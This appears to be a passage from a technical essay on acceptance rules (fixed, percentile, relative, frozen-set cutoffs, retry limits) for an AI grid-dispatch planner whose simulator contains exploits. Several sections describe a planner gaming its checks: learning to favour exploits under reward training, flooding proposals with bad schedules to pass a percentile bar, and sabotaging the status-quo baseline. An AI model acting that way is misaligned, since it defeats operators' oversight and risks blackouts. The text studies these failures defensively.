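When the average ordinary proposal improves from 0 to 10, the fixed cutoff passes 39 percent of proposals, while the percentile cutoff rises to 22.9 and still passes 10 percent. Accepted schedules are worth almost the same on average under both cutoffs. The ordinary schedules that the percentile cutoff accepts average 27.6 points, compared with 19.8 under the fixed cutoff, but exploits offset this advantage. They make up 1 percent of the schedules accepted under the percentile cutoff and 0.26 percent under the fixed cutoff. If a blackout lost twice as many points, accepted schedules would average 14.7 points under the fixed cutoff and 7.3 under the percentile cutoff.

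This assumes that a better planner's bad schedules are no more convincing than before, which may be optimistic. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared two language models of different sizes on mathematics problems. The larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often than the smaller model's under 16 of 19 reward models. When the threshold was reset for each language model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19. Operators who buy a better planner should therefore recalibrate a fixed cutoff even if the simulator hasn't changed.

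A pass/fail test has no threshold to reset. On one set of programming tasks, the share of wrong solutions that passed the tests ranged from 1.5 percent for a weak model to 31 percent for GPT-4o. (Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted solutions were more often wrong. Both can be true, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong solutions in the first place.)

The rules diverge much more when the proposals get worse. If the average falls to −20, the percentile cutoff drops to about −7 and still accepts a tenth of all proposals. Three quarters of the schedules it accepts are ordinary ones that are worse than the status quo, and the expected result is about −12 points.

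The chance of a blackout here is about 9 percent a week under the fixed cutoff, compared with 1 percent under the percentile cutoff. The fixed cutoff rejects all but one in 2,000 of the ordinary schedules but passes every exploit, so two thirds of the schedules it accepts are exploits. The search is limited to 100 proposals, so it accepts a schedule in only 14 percent of weeks, but an accepted schedule is worth −653 points on average.

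The operators would at least get a warning, because a search that used to succeed almost every week now fails in 86 percent of weeks. A sharp fall in the pass rate is a reason to stop using the planner rather than let it search for longer.

### Changes in the status quo, the simulator and the world

Suppose a cheap gas contract expires and the dispatchers' usual schedule falls to −30 points, while the planner's proposals stay the same. The baseline-relative cutoff drops to −17.2 and passes 96 percent of proposals, which are worth about zero on average. Nearly every accepted schedule achieves the required improvement of at least 12.8 points over the usual schedule, but the operators could have gained about 7.5 more points by drawing a few more schedules.

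If the dispatchers improve instead, and the status quo's score rises to 15, the fixed and percentile cutoffs still accept schedules worth 7.5. The operators lose half the value of their own schedule every week, and neither rule would reveal the loss because neither uses the status quo's score. The relative cutoff rises too, but to 27.8, where more than a quarter of the accepted schedules are exploits.

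If exploits become ten times as common, they make up about a tenth of accepted schedules whether the operators set the bar as a number, a margin or a percentile. The damage is roughly equal because all three rules use the same score.

The halved scores could come from a software update that reports savings in units of 40,000 dollars. A cutoff of 12.8 then demands 25.6 of the old points, and so does a margin of 12.8 over zero. Only 0.6 percent of proposals pass, and 16 percent of those are exploits. (Doubling every score would have lowered the effective cutoff to 6.4 and, by luck, slightly improved the result.)

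Suppose that, instead of a change in the planner, a rise in the gas price takes 20 points off every ordinary schedule on the grid, including the status quo. The relative cutoff also falls by 20, and the expected result is about −12, nearly 8 points better than the status quo. With a fixed cutoff of 12.8, the expected result is about −109. A fixed cutoff is therefore better suited to an absolute requirement, such as a minimum amount of spare capacity, than to savings that depend on fuel prices.

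### Current proposals or a frozen set

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) writes the percentile threshold as $M_{q,P}$, where $P$ is the reference distribution. If $P$ is the planner's own current output, the threshold rises and falls with the quality of that output. The same share of proposals always passes, so passing shows only that a schedule is good compared with the planner's other proposals.

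A frozen set removes that problem and behaves almost exactly like a fixed cutoff when the planner changes. It differs from a fixed cutoff when the simulator or the world changes, because the operators can then rescore the old schedules if they have kept them. If they have kept only the score at the 90th percentile, they have a fixed cutoff.

When the gas price rises, the old schedules lose 20 points too, so the frozen percentile gives the same result as the relative cutoff, −12. But a frozen set does become outdated. Once a coal station closes, old schedules that relied on it can't run, and the operators have to replace them with new ones that people have checked.

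It is tempting to refresh the set with schedules the planner has produced. Suppose the operators take the top 10 percent of current proposals, retrain the planner to produce schedules like those, and repeat:

1. In the original proposals, 0.1 percent are exploits. In the top tenth, 1 percent are.
2. After retraining, 1 percent of the proposals are exploits, and they make up 10 percent of the new top tenth.
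3. After another round, 10 percent of the proposals are exploits, and they fill the top tenth completely.

Taking the top tenth three times leaves the top thousandth of the original proposals, which in this example is exactly the exploits, even though nobody chose a $q$ of 0.001. Under a fixed cutoff or a frozen percentile, the process stops after the first round because all the retrained planner's schedules already pass, so the share of exploits stays at about 1 percent.

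*Embedded Agency* compares the risk level in a quantilizer to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly suddenly. When the reference set changes, the risk level changes too, even if no one adjusts the percentile.

### Limiting the number of proposals

A limit on the search does more than save computing time. If the planner may make at most $K$ independent proposals, the chance that the search returns plan $p$ is

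$$\pi(p)\,\frac{1-(1-r)^K}{r} \;\le\; \pi(p)\,\min\!\left(K,\ \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

where $\pi(p)$ is the chance of proposing it in one draw and $r$ is the pass rate. The fraction is a sum of $K$ terms, none of which exceeds 1. So a limit of 10 keeps any plan from becoming more than 10 times as likely as it was in a single draw, which is the same factor that a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ allows.

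With the worse planner, cutting the limit from 100 to 10 improves the result under the fixed cutoff from −92 to about −10. But in normal weeks, the lower limit leaves a third of searches with nothing, and the expected result falls from 7.5 to 4.9 points.

The best bar also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Iyengar tested this on 492 real software issues, with a language model estimating the probability that each proposed fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because it rejected good fixes and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's recommended method used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

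The dispatch operators could apply the same idea within a single search. On the last draw, they should accept any plan that scores above the status quo, since the alternative is to run the status quo. This gains 3.0 points on average, so the cutoff on the second-to-last draw should be 3.0. The cutoff should be 4.7 on the draw before that and, if ten draws are allowed, 8.2 on the first.

How a high limit affects the computation needed per accepted schedule depends on whether pass rates vary between weeks. If every week has the same pass rate $r$, each accepted schedule takes $1/r$ simulations on average, whatever the limit. *The Retry Tax* (2026) explains that the average can be higher when tasks differ, because it has to include the computation used on tasks still unsolved at the limit. Suppose half of weeks are easy, with a pass rate of 50 percent, and half are hard, with a pass rate of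 1 percent. Each accepted schedule then takes an average of 3.9 simulations with a limit of 1, 10.6 with a limit of 10, and 40 with a limit of 100.

More attempts can also make the answers worse. *PANINI-DR* (2026), which describes an AI research system with a built-in checker, varied how many times the system could retry after a failed check. On 150 questions, accuracy was 67.3 percent with a limit of 1, 72.0 with 2, 73.3 with 5 and 66.0 with 10. The final drop was 11 questions, so it may be partly chance. Meanwhile, the number of findings that still carried a warning fell from 128 to none, so anyone who watched only the checker would have seen steady progress.

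Stopping at the first accepted answer also means that wrongly accepted answers are never corrected. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) gave two small models 72 tasks and let them try again only if an answer failed a set of public checks. One model's first answers passed the checks on 54 tasks, but 17 of those answers failed the final tests. Even if the model had solved all 18 remaining tasks on a second attempt, it would have scored only 55 out of 72. Every answer the checks rejected also failed the final tests. In a case like this, the operators would gain more from a better check than from more attempts.

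### When the planner searches for plans that pass

All these calculations assume that the bar doesn't affect which schedules the planner draws. A planner that is given the bar, or learns about it from rejections, can tailor its schedules to meet it.

Suppose the operators train the planner by rewarding it whenever a schedule passes a fixed cutoff of 12.8. Training will favour an exploit that scores 60 over an ordinary type of schedule, even though points above the cutoff earn nothing, because forecasts change every week. If the ordinary type scores 17.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, it passes in about 83 percent of weeks, while the exploit passes every time. This can happen without any malice in the planner. *Embedded Agency* points out that a large enough space of options is bound to contain some that work like an adversary's strategy, and that a powerful enough search will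 find them.

The *PANINI-DR* system gives a small example of how a search responds to its checker. With a limit of 5, the checker approved 101 proposals that followed an earlier rejection. In 40 of these the system had a new answer, and in 37 it had paired an earlier answer with a new citation. Some of those 37 answers may have been right but badly sourced at first, while others may have been wrong and passed because the new citation happened to satisfy the checker. The counts alone can't distinguish these cases.

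The planner can also move some bars. If it has to place a schedule in the top 10 percent of its own proposals, it can submit 90 terrible schedules, and the other ten will pass however mediocre they are. If it has to beat the status quo, it can run the reservoirs down this week so that the dispatchers' schedule does badly next week. It can't move a fixed cutoff or a frozen percentile, so it can pass those only by finding a schedule with a high score.

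Choosing a plan at random gives some protection if the operators do the choosing. Everitt and colleagues compare it to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is slow on a few unlucky inputs. Shuffling the input first makes no difference if it is already random, but helps when someone may have arranged the worst case. Similarly, choosing randomly among high-scoring plans helps because the search tends to lead toward errors. It doesn't help if the planner has filled the high-scoring group with copies of one exploit.

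Wang and colleagues choose a threshold assuming that the model will respond to it. Their result requires correct utilities and a penalty that keeps the model near its original distribution. Neither condition holds for a planner that is free to search for errors in the simulator.

The operators can also give the planner less to learn from. *The Retry Tax* studies retries in which each new attempt starts from the original prompt and a clean workspace, with no information about earlier runs. For dispatch, this would mean not telling the planner why a schedule failed, or even that it failed. Retraining on accepted schedules would leak the same information more slowly. The rule should also stay outside the planner's control because, as *Embedded Agency* notes, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor.

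### A combined rule

The operators could combine the rules so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses:

1. Draw a schedule from a model trained to imitate the dispatchers' record.
2. Score it, and require a score that would put it in the top 10 percent of the frozen record, re-scored under this week's conditions.
3. Require a gain of at least 5 points over the status quo in the same simulation.
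4. Estimate the blackout risk with a separate model, and reject the schedule if the risk is above a ceiling.
5. Accept the first schedule that passes every test, and stop after 20 draws.
6. If none passes, run the status quo, provided that it meets the ceiling on risk itself. Otherwise, run a backup schedule that does.

*Audit-First VAPO* (2026) uses a similar structure to decide which updates to admit. It accepts proposals with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to a second verifier. It accepts these only if the second verifier reaches the same answer with enough confidence. A disagreement, a missing reply or an exhausted budget counts as a rejection.

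To test the combined rule, suppose the imitation model starts with the same mix of schedules as the original planner. The separate risk model catches nine in ten exploits but also wrongly rejects one in five ordinary schedules. In the rows about proposals and exploits, the imitation model has drifted from the dispatchers without anyone noticing.

| Change | Expected result for the week | Weeks that end with the status quo |
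|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19% |
| Better proposals (mean 10) | 19.5 | under 0.1% |
| Worse proposals (mean −20) | −1.9 | 99% |
| Status quo falls to −30 | 7.4 | 19% |
| Status quo rises to 15 | 16.0 | 69% |
| Exploits ten times as common | 3.9 | 19% |
| Every score halved | 13.2 | 19% |

The combined rule beats the simple bars in every row except the one where the status quo falls, where it roughly matches the best of them. The limit of 20 prevents much of the damage from worse proposals. The margin over the status quo matters only once the status quo improves, when it stops the operators from replacing a schedule worth 15 with one worth less. The frozen record handles the halved scores.

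However, most of the improvement comes from the risk model, which the example assumes works. If the risk model has the same error about coal units as the simulator and catches no exploits, the result in a normal week falls from 13.2 to 4.0, which is worse than the fixed cutoff alone. With exploits ten times as common, it falls from 3.9 to −82.

Second opinions often share mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made the judges slightly more likely to accept wrong answers, but on a set of hard science questions it cut wrong acceptances by a quarter. Because the effect varies, the operators would have to test their own risk model on known exploits. More simulated scores won't substitute for that test.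 Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of errors is possible, no agent that sees only the observed rewards can guarantee regret below half of the worst possible.

The combined rule also rejects many good plans. About 31 percent of ordinary schedules beat the status quo by at least 5 points, and the rule rejects 74 percent of those. The percentile requirement rejects 68 percent of them, and the risk model rejects a fifth of the rest. Most of these rejections only require another simulation, because the next draw may pass. The main loss comes in the 19 percent of weeks when all 20 draws fail, because in nearly every such week at least one rejected schedule would have beaten the status quo by 5 points or more. Compared with a search that always finds an acceptable schedule, the operators give up about 3 points a week, or roughly 60,000 dollars.

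Raising the limit to 50 draws would recover most of that, bringing the expected result to 16.0 points in a normal week. But if the proposals got worse, the expected loss would grow from 1.9 points to 4.6. Drawing from an imitation of the dispatchers also has a drawback, because the operators will almost never see a schedule that no dispatcher would have written. If they had a planner whose ordinary schedules averaged 10 points, and its exploits were no more common, a plain fixed cutoff would give them 17.2 points a week, 4 more than the combined rule.
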